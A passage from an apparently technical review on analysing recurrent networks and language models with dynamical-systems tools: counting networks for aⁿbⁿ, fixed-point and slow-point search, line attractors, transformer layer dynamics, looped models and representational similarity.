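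Near the saddle, states approach it along the direction (1, −1.37) and move away along (1, 0.37). The trajectories that end at the saddle form the border between the two basins. The starting points (0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, −0.2) lie on opposite sides of this border, so the first leads to (1, ½) and the second to (−1, −½). Sussillo and Barak point out that a saddle with a single unstable direction can draw in trajectories from a large region and send them to either of two attractors. Simulating a system forwards finds its attractors and simulating it backwards finds its repellers, but neither finds its saddles, so finding them in a large network requires a numerical search.

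The stability tests for discrete steps and continuous time can give opposite results for the same weights. *Learning fixed points of recurrent neural networks by reparameterizing the network model* (2023) gives both tests for a type of network whose two versions have the same fixed points. The unit with w = −10 has a slope of −2.5 at its fixed point, 0.5, so the point repels when the unit updates in steps. In the continuous version, h′ = −h + σ(5 − 10h), the eigenvalue is −1 − 2.5 = −3.5, so the same point attracts. A single unit in continuous time cannot alternate. The networks in the next study updated in steps, and their solution depended on alternation.

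### Learning to count

Wiles and Elman chose the language aⁿbⁿ, whose strings are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. No finite automaton can recognise this language, so computer scientists normally process it with a stack or a counter.

They trained 20 networks, each with only two hidden units, to predict the next letter in a series of such strings. The training set contained 356 strings with n from 1 to 11, and 129 of them were simply ab. Nobody can predict when the first b will come, because n is random. After the first b, a correct network predicts b until the last b arrives, then predicts the a that opens the next string.

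After a million letters of training, nine networks could handle strings up to n = 7, and one reached n = 11. The others predicted the current letter would come again. After two million letters, four networks reached n = 12 and one reached n = 18, well beyond the training strings. After three million, no network could go beyond n = 11. Those that had generalised had lost their solution, and many had gone back to predicting a repeat of the current letter. Further groups of 20 networks gave much the same results, and each group included at least one network that reached about n = 18. Wiles and Elman analysed a network of this kind.

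Both hidden units oscillated, although Wiles and Elman had expected one to act as a counter, with an activation that rose or fell steadily with each a. During the a's, one unit alternated around a fixed point, moving closer to it each time, while the other was almost inactive. When the first b arrived, the units exchanged roles. The second unit alternated around its own fixed point, moving further away each time, until the state crossed the line at which the output unit switches from predicting b to predicting a. Wiles and Elman compare this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind for the same number of turns.

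A simplified version with one number, the state's deviation from the fixed point, shows why this works. The deviation starts at 1. Each a multiplies it by −0.7, and each b multiplies it by −1/0.7, or about −1.43. The network predicts the end of the string when the deviation exceeds 0.7.

| String | Deviation after each a | Deviation after each b |
|---|---|---|
| aaabbb | −0.70, 0.49, −0.34 | 0.49, −0.70, 1.00 |
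| aaaabbbb | −0.70, 0.49, −0.34, 0.24 | −0.34, 0.49, −0.70, 1.00 |

Each b undoes one a, so the deviation returns to 1 after exactly n b's, for any n. Because the sign alternates, the second-to-last value is negative, and the threshold only has to separate 1.00 from 0.49, the value one step earlier. If both factors were positive, the second-to-last value would be 0.70, and the threshold would have to separate 0.70 from 1.00.

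During the a phase, the current count seems to be recoverable from the network's state. The deviation is −0.34 after three a's and 0.24 after four, so someone who knew the factor and the starting point could work out the count. If these states were the same, the network could not produce the right number of b's. Wiles and Elman write that the state gives the number of b's still to come but not the current count, which seems too strong for this phase. The abstract of a later paper by Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman, *A recurrent neural network that learns to count* (1999), does describe such networks as building counters in state space.

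### Matching the two rates

The simplified version requires the two factors to multiply to 1. *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995), a technical report that preceded the 1999 paper, checked this in four trained networks. It compared the largest eigenvalue at the fixed point for a with the largest at the fixed point for b:

| Network | Longest n | Eigenvalue for a | Eigenvalue for b | Product |
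|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 16 | −0.71 | −1.46 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.24 | 1.29 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 25 | −0.64 | −1.54 | 0.98 |

Networks 2 and 4 oscillated, and both handled longer strings than any in the training set. Network 1 had the design that Wiles and Elman had expected. Its state moved steadily towards one attractor during the a's and towards another during the b's. The steps in the two phases did not match, and at n = 9 the network predicted the end of the string one b too early.

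Rodriguez and colleagues' first condition for success is that the two rates match. Their second is that the first b carries the count from one fixed point to the neighbourhood of the other. The fixed point for b is a saddle, which attracts the state along one line. If the fixed point for a lies on that line, the first b moves the state quickly along it while preserving the small deviation that encodes n.

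Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, give an example with eight a's and eight b's. During the a's, the state approaches an attractor at (0.44, 0.03). The first b moves it close to a saddle at (0.05, 0.41), and the eighth b moves it across the output line. The saddle's eigenvalues are −0.35 and −1.36, so it attracts strongly in one direction and repels in the other. The largest eigenvalue at the attractor is −0.775, and its product with the saddle's −1.36 is 1.05.

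*Learning the Dynamics of Embedded Clauses* (Bodén and Blair, 2003) tested both conditions on a larger sample of 60 oscillating second-order networks. The average eigenvalues were −0.68 and −1.42, and their product averaged 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.07. The average distance between the fixed point for a and the saddle's attracting line was 0.00. All 60 networks had learned the task, so the results show that successful oscillating networks meet the conditions, but not how many unsuccessful ones do.

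About 15% of the successful networks in that study used a different solution, with complex eigenvalues. The state spiralled inwards during the a's and outwards in the opposite direction during the b's. The angles of the two rotations also had to match. Each step rotated the state by about 60 degrees, and the two angles differed by an average of only 0.03 radians, or less than two degrees.

The same principle extends to strings of a's, b's and c's in equal numbers, which a single stack can't check. Wiles and colleagues describe a network with two hidden units that counts the b's in two ways. The deviation from the b saddle grows along one direction, which cancels the a's, and shrinks along the other, which stores the number of b's for comparison with the c's. The eigenvalues for a and b multiply to 1.03 (−0.725 × −1.42), and those for b and c to 1.02 (−0.762 × −1.34). The dynamics thus differ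 little between two languages that automata theory puts in different classes. *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting* (Rodriguez and Wiles, 1997) extends the analysis to a simple palindrome language, for which the network also has to copy and store counts.

### What happens on longer strings

A dendrogram of the hidden vectors would represent this solution poorly. In the simplified version, the deviations after five to ten a's are −0.17, 0.12, −0.08, 0.06, −0.04 and 0.03. Average linkage divides them into two branches, one for odd counts and one for even counts. An analyst might conclude that the network distinguishes odd from even counts, which is irrelevant to the task. The differences within each branch, which determine how many b's the network will predict, would appear as low joins that get lower as the strings get longer. The analyst also couldn't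 use the tree to calculate what the network will do with a longer string.

The eigenvalues can be used to estimate the string length at which a network fails. Suppose the factor for a stays at −0.7 but the product of the two factors is 0.96, the average that Bodén and Blair found. After n a's and n b's, the deviation is 0.96ⁿ instead of 1. At n = 9 it falls below the threshold of 0.7, and the network misses the end of the string. If the product is 1.04, the deviation becomes too large, and from n = 12 the network predicts the end two b's too early. Real networks are not exactly linear, so these lengths are only illustrative, but they show how an error too small to notice on short strings builds up with each letter. Wiles and Elman removed some of this error by adjusting the recurrent weights slightly by hand, after which their network could process strings up to n = 85.

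Even a perfect match would not allow unlimited counting on a real computer. Near an activation of 0.44, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000003 apart. A deviation that shrinks by a factor of 0.7 with each a becomes smaller than this after 49 a's, and further a's then no longer change the activation. More generally, a recurrent network with D hidden values of k bits each is equivalent to a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states (*Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, 2025), so it must fail at some length. Factors closer to −1 postpone the failure because the deviation shrinks more slowly.

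Wiles and colleagues accept that their networks are finite automata in this sense, and calculate that 100 states would be enough to describe a network that counts up to n = 49. That description would be correct, but it would not explain how a network trained on short strings came to handle much longer ones, since each new length requires new states. Two matched rates explain this ability with the same few numbers for every length. The 1990s theorems about noise also apply, and Wiles and colleagues expect noise to make errors gradually more likely as strings get longer.

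Current language models fail more suddenly when they count. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 counted exactly, apart from a few slips, up to a length of 317 and then failed within a narrow band of lengths. Accuracy collapsed in the same way in all 294 measurements across models, though at different lengths. These measurements cover only the models' answers, so they do not show whether the limit comes from anything like the shrinking deviations in Elman's networks.

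### Why training loses the solution

Wiles and Elman's best networks lost the ability to count while they were still training on the same strings. Bodén and colleagues traced this to the bifurcation at a slope of −1. The unit for the a's needs a slope just above −1 so that it can alternate many times before it settles, and the unit for the b's needs a slope just below −1. The useful weights therefore lie close to the bifurcation on both sides, where a small change can turn an attractor into a repeller. A network that starts with small weights must also move its unit for the b's across the bifurcation to find the solution.

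In the observed training runs, the weights first moved smoothly towards the border, then fluctuated until one large change moved the network out of the useful region. The training method adjusts each weight in proportion to the gradient of the error, and this gradient varied wildly near the border. Differences in length between successive strings were another possible cause, but they were not related to the fluctuations.

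Bodén and colleagues ran a cluster analysis on the weights of about 200 successful networks. The eight main clusters were the eight symmetrical versions of one solution, which differ only in details such as which hidden unit performs which function. This is good evidence that ordinary training finds one kind of generalising solution in these networks, but other solutions exist. In *Inductive Bias in Context-Free Language Learning*, Tonkes, Blair and Wiles used trial and error instead of gradients, making small random changes to all the weights and keeping them only if the network could then handle longer strings or made a smaller error on the next length.

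With ordinary training, 13 of 100 networks had reached n = 12, and none had passed more than 20 of the 10,000 tests during its training. Trial and error reached n = 12 in 18 of 50 runs, and no run lost a length it had mastered. The best network reached n = 53. Of the 21 networks with two negative self-weights, which oscillate, 6 succeeded. Of the 13 with two positive self-weights, which count by moving steadily in one direction, 11 succeeded, and one went from n = 33 to n = 45 in a single change. The steady counter that Wiles and Elman had expected is therefore a workable solution, and its poor record came at least partly from the training method.

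Later research supports the link between bifurcations and unstable training. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) proved for a class of ReLU networks that certain bifurcations drive the gradient towards infinity or zero, which can cause sudden jumps in the error. But bifurcations can also accompany learning. *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) tracked the largest eigenvalue at each fixed point throughout training on a task with a hidden rhythm. Accuracy hardly improved while the fixed points for both input symbols were stable, and the network learned the rhythm as they became unstable.

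Units without an upper limit avoid the shrinking deviations, because they can add 1 for each a and subtract 1 for each b. *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, 2023) gives the exact conditions under which a single linear unit counts correctly. Networks trained in the standard way generally did not meet these conditions, so even the simplest counter is hard to learn precisely.

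In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) found a similar weakness in LSTMs, recurrent networks with a separate memory cell that can in principle act as a counter. They trained the networks on strings of up to 40 letters and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The learned counters tended to collapse, but accuracy did not always drop, because the output layer could still tell correct strings from incorrect ones if the two differed greatly.

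## Fixed points and slow regions in large trained networks

The counting networks had two hidden units, so analysts could plot the whole state space and see where the state settled. In networks with hundreds of units, they have to search for fixed points numerically. Sussillo and Barak described such a search in 2013, and it has become the standard way to analyse trained recurrent networks. Applying it to language models is harder because most of them don't repeat a single update rule.

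### Searching for places where the state barely moves

Sussillo and Barak treat the network as a system in continuous time, x′ = F(x), where x is the network's state and F(x) its velocity. They define

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²,

which is half the squared speed. It is zero at fixed points and positive everywhere else. An optimisation program starts from some state and adjusts it step by step to lower q, while the weights stay as they are. Sussillo and Barak run the program many times, starting from states that the network visits while it performs its task.

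The equations x′ = x and y′ = −y, which have a saddle at (0, 0), show why simulation would not find the same points as minimising q. A state that starts at (0.1, 0.1) moves away from the saddle whether time runs forwards or backwards, reaching (2.0, 0.005) or (0.005, 2.0) after three units of time. But q is ½(x² + y²), which is smallest at the saddle, so lowering q from (0.1, 0.1) leads straight there.

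At each minimum x\*, the analyst computes the Jacobian J and approximates the velocity at a small distance d by

F(x\* + d) ≈ F(x\*) + Jd.

At a fixed point, F(x\*) is zero, so the eigenvalues of J show whether the point is stable, as they did for small networks. The linear approximation can also work at a slow point, where F(x\*) is small but not zero, provided that Jd is larger than both F(x\*) and the neglected terms.

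Two equations show when a slow point is good enough:

x₁′ = x₂ − x₁² − 0.26

x₂′ = x₁ − x₂

The second velocity is zero only if x₁ = x₂, and the first is then −(x₁ − ½)² − 0.01, which is never zero. The system therefore has no fixed point, but q has a minimum at (0.5, 0.505), where both velocities are −0.005. The eigenvalues there are 0 and −2, so states quickly converge on a common path and then drift along it, taking about 60 units of time to get past the minimum. Replacing 0.26 with 0.24 would give the system two fixed points, and Sussillo and Barak call the minimum that remains after they vanish a ghost. If a network has to store something for only five units of time, this slow point will do almost as well as a fixed point. Noise can also make a slow point impossible to distinguish from a fixed point.

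### A memory for three bits

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits. Each of its three inputs is silent except for occasional brief pulses of +1 or −1. The matching output must show the sign of the latest pulse on that input and ignore the other two. The network therefore needs eight memories, one for each combination of signs.

They drove the network through all the transitions between memories, picked 600 of the states along the way and minimised q starting from each. The searches ended at 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones. The network moved to one memory or another from a state just beside one of these saddles, depending on which side the state was on. The other two fixed points had four unstable directions each and no obvious use.

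Cluster analysis might also have found the eight memories, but not how the network switches between them. Saddles can mark the borders between basins, so a pulse should change the memory once it pushes the state past a saddle. Sussillo and Barak tested this on the transition from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) by increasing the pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. As the pulse grew, the trajectory passed closer to the saddle until it crossed to the new memory. Since some pulse size had to bring the state to the border between the basins, this confirmed that the saddle found by the search lies on that border, at least for this transition.

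Nobody designed these saddles. Some of the twelve pairs of memories that differ by a single bit had more than one saddle between them, unlike in networks that engineers build to store eight patterns.

### Sine waves at 51 frequencies

Another of their networks, with 200 units, produced a sine wave whose frequency depended on a constant input. The 51 input levels corresponded to frequencies from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per unit of time, so a full wave lasted between about 10 and 63 units of time. Each input level gives the network a different update rule with its own fixed points, so Sussillo and Barak included the input in F and searched separately at each level.

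For each of the 51 inputs, Sussillo and Barak found a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, with two unstable directions and 198 stable ones. The unstable directions had a pair of complex eigenvalues, a ± bi, which makes nearby states spiral outwards and turn through b radians per unit of time. In every case, b closely matched the target frequency. This agreement was not guaranteed, because the network's path lay far from the fixed point. They checked the linear approximation along the path and found that the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic one.

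The linear approximation gives the frequency but can't explain the wave's constant height, since a linear spiral would grow forever. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, explained this height for a similar generator with 100 units. They found a curved two-dimensional surface that passes through the fixed point and attracts nearby states, and fitted polynomial equations to the movement on it. These equations have a limit cycle that attracts all the states around it. For a target of 1.9 cycles per second, the equations gave 1.92 and the full network 1.91.

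### Adding up evidence along a line

A memory for a number that can take any value requires more than a few separate attractors. The simplest solution is a line attractor, a line or curve of fixed points. If something pushes the state off the line, it returns to the line, but if something pushes it along the line, it stays at its new position. Two units are enough to build one:

h₁(t+1) = h₁(t) + 0.5h₂(t)

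h₂(t+1) = 0.5h₂(t)

Every state with h₂ = 0 is a fixed point. If the network is at (0, 0) and an input adds (0, 1), the state then moves through (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.25) towards (1, 0). If the input is (1, −1) instead, the state moves through (0.5, −0.5) and (0.25, −0.25) back towards (0, 0). The second input has no lasting effect, even though it initially pushes the state along the line of fixed points, while the first has a lasting effect despite being at right angles to that line. This happens because the equations preserve the sum h₁ + h₂, which is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second.

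*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) looks for such a line in networks that read a review word by word and judge whether it is positive or negative. The paper studies four types of recurrent network trained on three collections of reviews. Its main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Two or three principal components accounted for about 90% of the variance in the LSTM's states. In untrained networks the variance was spread over many more components, so training had produced the simpler structure.

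These networks update in steps, so the researchers minimised the squared distance between a state and the next one, with the input set to zero. They found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve roughly aligned with the readout weights. Words such as "amazing" moved the state towards one end of the curve and words such as "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words had little effect.

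The Jacobian at each fixed point shows how long a word's effect on the network lasts. A disturbance along a direction with eigenvalue λ falls to 37% of its original size after 1/|ln λ| words. At a typical fixed point, this time was about 1,000 words for the slowest direction and about 100 for the next two. After 175 words, about the length of the average review, a disturbance keeps 84% of its size if the eigenvalue is 0.999, 17% if it is 0.99, and practically none if it is 0.9.

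The long-term effect of a word x also depends on the left eigenvector ℓ, which satisfies ℓJ = λℓ. After k more words, the effect along the slowest direction is

λᵏ (ℓ · J_in x) r,

where J_in contains the derivatives of the update rule with respect to the input, and r is the ordinary eigenvector for λ. In the two-unit example, ℓ is (1, 1) and r is (1, 0), so ℓ determines how much of an input the network keeps and r determines where it keeps it. For the sentiment networks, ℓ · J_in x had opposite signs for positive and negative words and was close to zero for neutral ones, while r pointed along the curve. The network was in effect keeping a running total of positive and negative words.

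A running total ignores word order. A simple classifier that also ignored it was right on 93.4% of the Yelp reviews, against 95.1% for the LSTM, and on IMDB film reviews it did better than all four recurrent networks. So the line attractor can account for most of the performance, but not for the LSTM's advantage on Yelp. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspect that an additional mechanism handles phrases such as "not bad", but their analysis did not identify it.

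### Fixed points that the search misses

Minimising q is not guaranteed to find every fixed point, and a rule from topology shows that it missed some in the three-bit memory. In a continuous-time network whose units have bounted outputs, fixed points with an even number of unstable directions (including none) must outnumber those with an odd number by exactly one. This follows from the Poincaré–Hopf theorem and assumes that no eigenvalue is exactly zero. For example, a single unit with two attractors and one repeller satisfies the rule. In the three-bit network, the search found 8 + 2 = 10 fixed points with an even number of unstable directions and 16 with an odd number, so at least seven more must exist. A memory made of three independent switches, each with two attractors and a repeller, would have six fixed points with exactly two unstable directions, but the search found none of these.

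The missing points probably matter little for the task, since Sussillo and Barak searched from states that the network visited. An analyst who wants to know how the network responds to unusual disturbances should start from a wider range of states. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, also mention directional fibers. These are curves along which the velocity always points in the same or the opposite direction, so following them can lead to further fixed points.

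The analyst must also decide how small q has to be for a point to count as slow. Marraffa and colleagues object that this threshold is subjective. One remedy is to vary it, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues got similar results when they did.

### Predictions away from a fixed point

The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that a system behaves like its linear approximation close to a fixed point if no eigenvalue lies on the border between stable and unstable. Line attractors fail this condition because a small displacement along the line neither grows nor shrinks. Smith and colleagues write that this has not seemed to cause major problems in practice, but that being farther from the fixed point can cause them.

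Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the LSTM with its linear approximation at the nearest fixed point. After one word, the predicted state was off by about 10%. The errors accumulated over many words, and the linearised network classified reviews much less accurately than the LSTM. A linear model trained directly on the reviews was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM, so the task did not require much nonlinearity, and the linearised network's errors came from the approximation.

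As a remedy, Smith and colleagues propose training the recurrent network together with a linear model that switches between fixed points. A small additional network selects a point for the current state, and the linear model uses the recurrent network's Jacobian at that point to compute its next state. Training optimises both models for the task, keeps their states close together and moves the selected points towards fixed points. On a three-bit memory task, the linear model followed whole trials with much less error than the usual approximation, even though the latter restarted from the correct state at every step.

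However, joint training can change the network it is supposed to explain. In the three-bit task, the network ended up with eight fixed points in a different arrangement from the one ordinary training produced. The arrangement also changed when Smith and colleagues started joint training from an already trained network. On a task that required adding up evidence, joint training made little difference to the fixed points. The method is therefore a good way to build a network that people can analyse, but anyone using it on an existing network has to check that the network still solves the task in the same way.

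### Changing inputs and temporary growth

The usual search for fixed points holds the input constant, although in most tasks the input keeps changing. For the sentiment networks, zero was a reasonable value to hold it at because the average word vector was very close to zero. For inputs that change more slowly, an analyst can find the fixed points at each input value and track how they move.

Marraffa and colleagues did this for a network of 100 units that receives two streams of evidence and a cue indicating which stream to judge. Earlier researchers had explained this network with a line attractor, but Marraffa and colleagues found that, without evidence, the line was a slow path to a single attractor. With evidence, the network had two attractors, one for each answer, and an unstable fixed point between them. The equation η′ = η − η³ + s behaves similarly if s stands for the evidence.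 When s is 0.2, it has attractors at −0.88 and 1.09 and a repeller at −0.21, so a state that starts at 0 moves to the positive attractor. When s is −0.2, the repeller is at 0.21 and the same state moves to the negative attractor. The evidence determines the answer by shifting the border between the basins. Marraffa and colleagues found that even evidence that at first pushed the state the wrong way could lead to the right answer.

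A network may also give its answer before the state settles, and then the eigenvalues can be misleading. Take the Jacobian

```
 0.5   10
  0    0.5
```

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so every disturbance eventually dies out. But a disturbance of (0, 1) first becomes (10, 0.5), then (10, 0.25), (7.5, 0.125) and (5, 0.06). It grows tenfold before it shrinks, and a network that reads its output after two steps would depend on the growth. Matrices whose eigenvectors are not perpendicular, called non-normal, can have this effect. An analyst can detect it by multiplying the Jacobians along the actual trajectory and seeing how a disturbance changes over the number of steps the task takes.

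### Continuous attractors and small changes to the weights

An exact line attractor needs an eigenvalue of exactly 1 all along the line. Almost any small change to the weights destroys this, leaving a few separate fixed points with slow movement between them. Trained networks often already have this structure.

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to report the average of the last two input pulses, which requires it to remember two numbers. The search found a curved sheet of slow points with only two fixed points on it, rather than a plane of fixed points. The state drifted noticeably across the sheet when left alone for 1,000 seconds, but a trial took only about 30 seconds. When they added a fairly high level of random noise to the recurrent weights, the average squared error rose from about 0.0000001 to just under 0.01 and the outputs drifted visibly. The sheet stayed in roughly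 the same place, but the state moved faster along it.

The sheet therefore persisted under a change that would have destroyed an exact plane of fixed points. Marraffa and colleagues describe such structures as slow manifolds, which are curves or surfaces that attract nearby states and on which movement is slow but not zero. They applied this description to a network of 256 units that stores an angle. Others had described its memory as a ring attractor, a circle of fixed points, one for each angle. The fitted equations instead gave a circle with one stable and one unstable fixed point, joined by two slow paths. Given enough time, the network would therefore lose any stored angle and end up at the same point. The circle persists under small changes to the weights, which may explain why trained networks so often have one.

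### Layers and words as time steps

To study a transformer this way, an analyst must first decide what counts as time. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) describes two options. A horizontal trajectory follows the state at one layer as the model generates successive words or word fragments, while a vertical trajectory follows the state for a single word through the layers.

Layers look like time steps because each one adds an update to the residual stream:

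h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + f_ℓ(h(ℓ)).

This resembles a common method for simulating continuous motion, in which the computer repeatedly adds a small movement to the current position. But f_ℓ has different weights in each layer, so a state that layer 5 leaves unchanged may change in layer 6. The sequence also stops after the last layer, so we can't ask where the state would eventually settle. Along the horizontal trajectory the weights stay the same, but the input changes with every word and the model also uses the states of earlier words. The survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) classes ordinary feedforward networks as static, but says a transformer generating text can be interpreted as recurrent.

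Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, treated layers as time in Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the residual stream before each attention step and each feedforward step, which gave 64 vectors of 4,096 numbers for every text. To test for attractors, they moved the state to various points in the plane of the first two principal components and let the remaining layers run. The state tended to return towards its normal path after displacements in the middle of the network, but often ended up far away after displacements at the first layer or near the last.

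Fernando and Guitchounts cautiously call this behaviour attractor-like. Each displacement replaced the whole state with a point in the plane, which removed everything outside the plane, so the results may not apply to smaller changes. They also plotted each unit's activation against its rate of change and counted almost 11 rotations over the 64 steps, but practically none when they shuffled the layers. However, shuffling also destroys the regular alternation of attention and feedforward steps, and that alternation could cause rotations by itself. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) suggests this explanation for similar oscillations in models solving reasoning problems. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) adds that movement between layers is not enough to determine what a model computes.

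The Jacobian of a layer is well defined even if the network has no fixed points. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026), the same researchers calculated it for every layer of three language models. They included an untrained version of one model, OLMo 3 7B, as a control. About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, which they interpret as rotation. This high proportion is weak evidence of special organisation, because about 99% of the eigenvalues are complex in a random matrix with 4,096 rows of independent normal entries, which has on average only about 51 real ones.

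Their results for the whole network are more informative. They multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers to see how a small change at the bottom affects the top, and measured how many directions share the effect. This measure, the effective rank, is 2 if two directions share it equally and 1.4 if they share it nine to one. In Llama, it was about 7 out of a possible 4,096. In OLMo, it fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterwards, so training concentrated the effects of small changes in fewer directions.

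Much of this concentration came from non-normal structure like that of the small matrix above. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed this structure from Llama's Jacobians without changing the eigenvalues, the effective rank rose from 7 to 45. A similar change to the untrained OLMo had little effect. An analyst could therefore have learned little about the network as a whole from the eigenvalues of the separate layers.

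Jaca and colleagues followed small disturbances in both directions of time, mainly in a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. Across the layers, a disturbance grew quickly at first, stayed about the same size through the middle layers and shrank near the end. Attention and feedforward steps could amplify a disturbance, while normalisation, which rescales the state, counteracted the growth.

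To study the horizontal direction, Jaca and colleagues slightly changed the vectors for the prompt and had the model always choose the most probable next word. The two versions usually produced the same text for a while, and the distance between their states could even shrink. Once one word differed, the texts quickly diverged. They describe this as a sign of chaos, but in a typical chaotic system, such as Kolen's doubling rule, the distance grows steadily from the start. Here it mostly jumped when the model chose a different word, and an exponential curve generally fitted poorly, as they acknowledge. They therefore also measured how many words the model produces before the two versions first differ, which doesn't assume steady growth.

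### Models that repeat one block

Looped language models pass the state through the same block of layers several times before they produce a word. Unlike an ordinary transformer, they apply the same update rule on every pass, because the weights and the text so far stay fixed. We can therefore ask whether the state reaches a fixed point.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, tested four looped models on 256 mathematics problems. They ran each model for 128 passes and measured how far each earlier state was from the last one. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama adapted for looping converged quickly, but Ouro kept drifting.

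A block can converge even though its layers keep changing the state. Suppose a block has two layers, of which the first halves a number and the second adds 3. If the number is 6 at the start of a pass, it becomes 3 and then 6 again, so the block has a fixed point at 6. Blayney and colleagues found this kind of cycle in the three models that converged, where the state after each layer was the same on every pass.

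They also ran untrained models to see how much of this comes from the design. In Huginn, Parcae and the adapted Llama, the block receives the original input again on every pass. Untrained models with this feature converged under most of the normalisation schemes they tried, and none converged without it. Ouro's normalisation scheme prevented convergence even with the repeated input. So whether a model converges depends largely on its design. Similarly, random recurrent networks group their states before training.

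Cosine similarity can make a model appear to converge when it does not. In one of the untrained models, the state grew without limit, so each pass changed its direction less and less. The cosine similarity between states approached 1, although the distances between them did not shrink.

Blayney and colleagues also controlled stability directly by training small versions of Parcae in which a single number, ρ, set how much of the state each pass carries over to the next. Training used at most 16 passes. With ρ = 0.25, the model still predicted text about equally well when run for many more passes. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse. This experiment is better evidence than the comparison of finished models, which differ in many other ways.

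*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) interprets a fixed point as the end of the model's reasoning. This is true in that further passes will not change the result, but the result can still be wrong. Different words in the same text settle at different times. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) found that later words in Huginn sometimes settled before earlier ones, and that the number of passes a word took to settle correlated at only 0.14 with its position.

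For some words, the state does not appear to settle. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which introduced Huginn, reports that the state converged for many words but circled in an orbit or drifted steadily in one direction for others. The same patterns appeared from different starting states, so they did not result from Huginn's random choice of starting state. The paper suggests that the model uses orbits for tasks such as arithmetic. Blayney and colleagues found that the state reached a fixed point for the vast majority of words.

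An apparent orbit may also be a spiral that shrinks very slowly. If a pair of complex eigenvalues has a magnitude of 0.98, the spiral still has 27% of its original size after 64 passes, but only 0.6% after 256. Running the model for longer can therefore distinguish a lasting orbit from a slow spiral. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether these movements contribute to the computation or merely delay convergence. To find out, researchers would have to suppress the movement and see whether the answers change.

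## Whether two networks have the same internal structure

Sejnowski and Rosenberg compared the cluster trees of three NETtalk networks by eye and judged the networks to be similar. This method doesn't measure how similar two networks are or explain what their similarity means. Both problems came up in a philosophical dispute about whether two minds with different neurons can have the same thought.

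### Meaning as position in activation space

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a state's content, or what it is about, depends on its position in activation space relative to other states. States with similar contents lie close together. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore called this view state-space semantics, and in 1992 they objected that it could not apply to more than one network. States of two networks can share a position only if the networks' spaces have the same axes, and each axis represents the activation of one hidden unit. But two networks may have different numbers of hidden units, and even if the numbers match, the first unit in each may respond to different things. Churchland would have to explain when two axes have the same meaning, but his theory was supposed to explain sameness of meaning.

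Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the axes do not have to match. They gave two networks the same inputs, calculated the distance between the hidden vectors for every pair of inputs in each network, and correlated the two lists of distances. Shifting, rotating or mirroring all of a network's vectors leaves its distances unchanged, and scaling them all by the same factor leaves the correlation unchanged. The networks can have different numbers of hidden units, because each pair of inputs still has one distance in each network.

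They tried this on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample was a set of light readings at 12 wavelengths, which reached the networks in one of four encodings. The "real" encoding used 12 decimal numbers, the "binary" encoding wrote each reading as eight bits, and the "Gaussian" encoding spread each reading over five units. The "sequential" encoding used only the sample's number in the file, as three digits. This number carried some information because the file was sorted by colour. Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks with three hidden units on each encoding:

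| Encodings compared | Correlation of input distances | Correlation of hidden distances |
|---|---|---|
| Real and Gaussian | nearly 1 | above 0.8 |
| Binary with real or Gaussian | about 0.6 | above 0.8 |
| Sequential with the others | close to 0 | somewhat lower |

Networks with the same encoding but different starting weights had correlations above 0.87. A second experiment used networks with 1 to 10 hidden units. Those with one or two failed to learn. Among the others, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.93 for both encodings tested, real and sequential. The hidden distances correlated only weakly with the input distances (0.23 and 0.33), so the networks had not simply copied their inputs.

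Much of this agreement could come from the five categories alone. About a fifth of all pairs consist of two samples of the same colour. Suppose each network puts every colour in a tight clump, and the distances between clumps vary by about 20% around their mean. Two such networks would have a correlation of about 0.83 even if they arranged the five clumps in unrelated ways. The training targets had imposed the categories, so a high score may mean only that both networks had learned the task. The second experiment also found a much lower correlation, about 0.3, between networks trained on the real encoding and networks trained on the sequential one. Laakso and Cottrell attributed this to shorter training.

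In a longer article from 2000, they compared only the order of the distances, from shortest to longest. Shea reports that the trained networks again scored highly if they had at least three hidden units.

### What matching distances leave open

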